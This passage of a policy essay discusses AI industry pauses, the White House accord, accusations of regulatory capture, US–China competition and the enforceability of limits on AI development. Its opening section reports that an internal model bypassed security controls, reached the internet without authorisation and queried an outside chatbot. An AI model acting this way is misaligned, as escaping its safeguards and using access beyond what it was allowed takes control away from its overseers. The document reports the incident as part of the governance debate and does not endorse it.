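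### OpenAI's pauses and the White House accord

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In September, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Business Standard links the September pause to an internal model that bypassed security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The Press Trust of India reported that the model used this access to query an outside chatbot.

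These pauses show that a leading company can stop important work quickly when it believes it has a problem. But the pauses followed incidents, whereas Anthropic described its later delay as preventive. Altman and Brockman say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Outsiders can't measure that disadvantage, but a company that bears it alone has less reason to pause again.

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an attempt to set common standards without a law. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. Amodei says it also encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

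Amodei welcomed the accord but doesn't think it is enough. He argues that the public could be in danger if even one company broke its commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). That is a strong argument for a law if one dangerous model could cause a catastrophe. But if the risk rises gradually with the number of careless companies, an accord that most companies follow would still help.

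### Whether the companies are serving themselves

Critics have long suspected Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to pursue it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the company's June proposals would bring new accusations that it wanted strict rules to protect its dominance. In October somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it. UA.News reports that the revision concerned whether federal rules would override state rules.

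The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture usually happens slowly and in private, while the debate over AI is taking place in public. The leaked bill slightly weakens that reply, since the public wasn't meant to see it yet. The November outline is better evidence against capture, because it includes positions that a company seeking protection would normally oppose. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that states should be free to adopt stricter safety rules in most areas, and that complying with a federal law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

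The waiting period would also restrict companies at the frontier more than those behind it, since a follower could keep using its older models while the leader waited. Tests, audits and evaluators, however, would take up a larger share of a small company's budget, and a new competitor near the frontier might struggle to pay for them. The capture argument is therefore stronger against these requirements than against the waiting period.

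Self-interest can also weaken a company's promises. Anthropic called for slower progress while preparing to sell its shares, and raised $81.3 billion in November. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, told Scientific American that he didn't think an earlier Anthropic proposal was a genuine call to slow down. He believed Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead".

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives a more sympathetic explanation. A company might believe that advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. It could then sensibly ask everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone. The reasoning is valid, but each company may think it is the most careful, and then all of them would keep going.

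In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes the companies' view as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because none wants to slow down without some assurance that others won't take advantage. He adds that investors press them not to slow down, as the fall in AI shares after the September announcements showed. Embedded evaluators could provide some of that assurance, but they can't remove the pressure from investors.

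### Competition with China

Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the risk that China will catch up. Amodei answers that the United States should slow China as well. InfoCom reports that he would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off China's remote access to data centres, protect secret methods and model weights, and do more to prevent distillation. American companies could then use part of their lead to work more carefully.

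He estimates that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a single six-week delay would use up between about a tenth and a quarter of it. Repeated waits would use up more. In the table's worst case, a 90-day wait added to 90 days of research would halve the pace of American companies. A Chinese company that kept progressing at the Americans' original speed would close a 12-month lead in two years and a six-month lead in one. The real loss would be smaller, since other research would continue during the wait and followers tend to slow down as they have less to copy. But export controls alone might not preserve the lead for long.

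An international waiting period would avoid this problem if the United States and China could each verify that the other was observing it. In late September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei supports, but neither agreed to slow its companies down. Verification would be hard. Inspectors can see that a data centre is busy, but they would need access to the other country's most valuable commercial secrets to find out whether a new model is improving its successor.

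### Whether any of this is binding

Some critics think the proposals are too weak even if everybody complies. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence permanently. Amodei considers stopping AI development impossible and undesirable. OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever took a similar view in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), arguing that stopping superintelligence would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might not work. Altman and Brockman now write that they would rather never build it than lose human control, but they don't explain how the world would stop others from building it.

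As of early December 2026, no law required a waiting period or limited how quickly AI could improve itself. OpenAI's principles specify no penalty for a company that ignores them, and The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to Pachocki's limits. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that one section would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. One of the bill's sponsors has since published an explanation saying that more protective state laws would survive. Amodei's outline would go much further than requiring reports, by letting authorities stop a training run.

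The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that it is still unclear what lawmakers will do, and think the states may move faster. State bills can fail under federal pressure, however. In 2026, the White House helped defeat a Utah bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers.

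Even a popular law could take years to have any effect. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog estimates four to six years from the start of the process to an enforceable rule, because Congress has to pass the law and fund an agency, which then has to hire staff and write detailed regulations. On that schedule, a process that began in January 2027 would produce a rule between 2031 and 2033, long after Pachocki's earliest date for an avalanche of new training methods. California moved faster by writing the main duties into the law itself. SB 53 took effect about 15 months after the governor vetoed its stricter predecessor. But it mostly requires companies to publish and report, which is much easier to put into practice than a limit on the pace of research.
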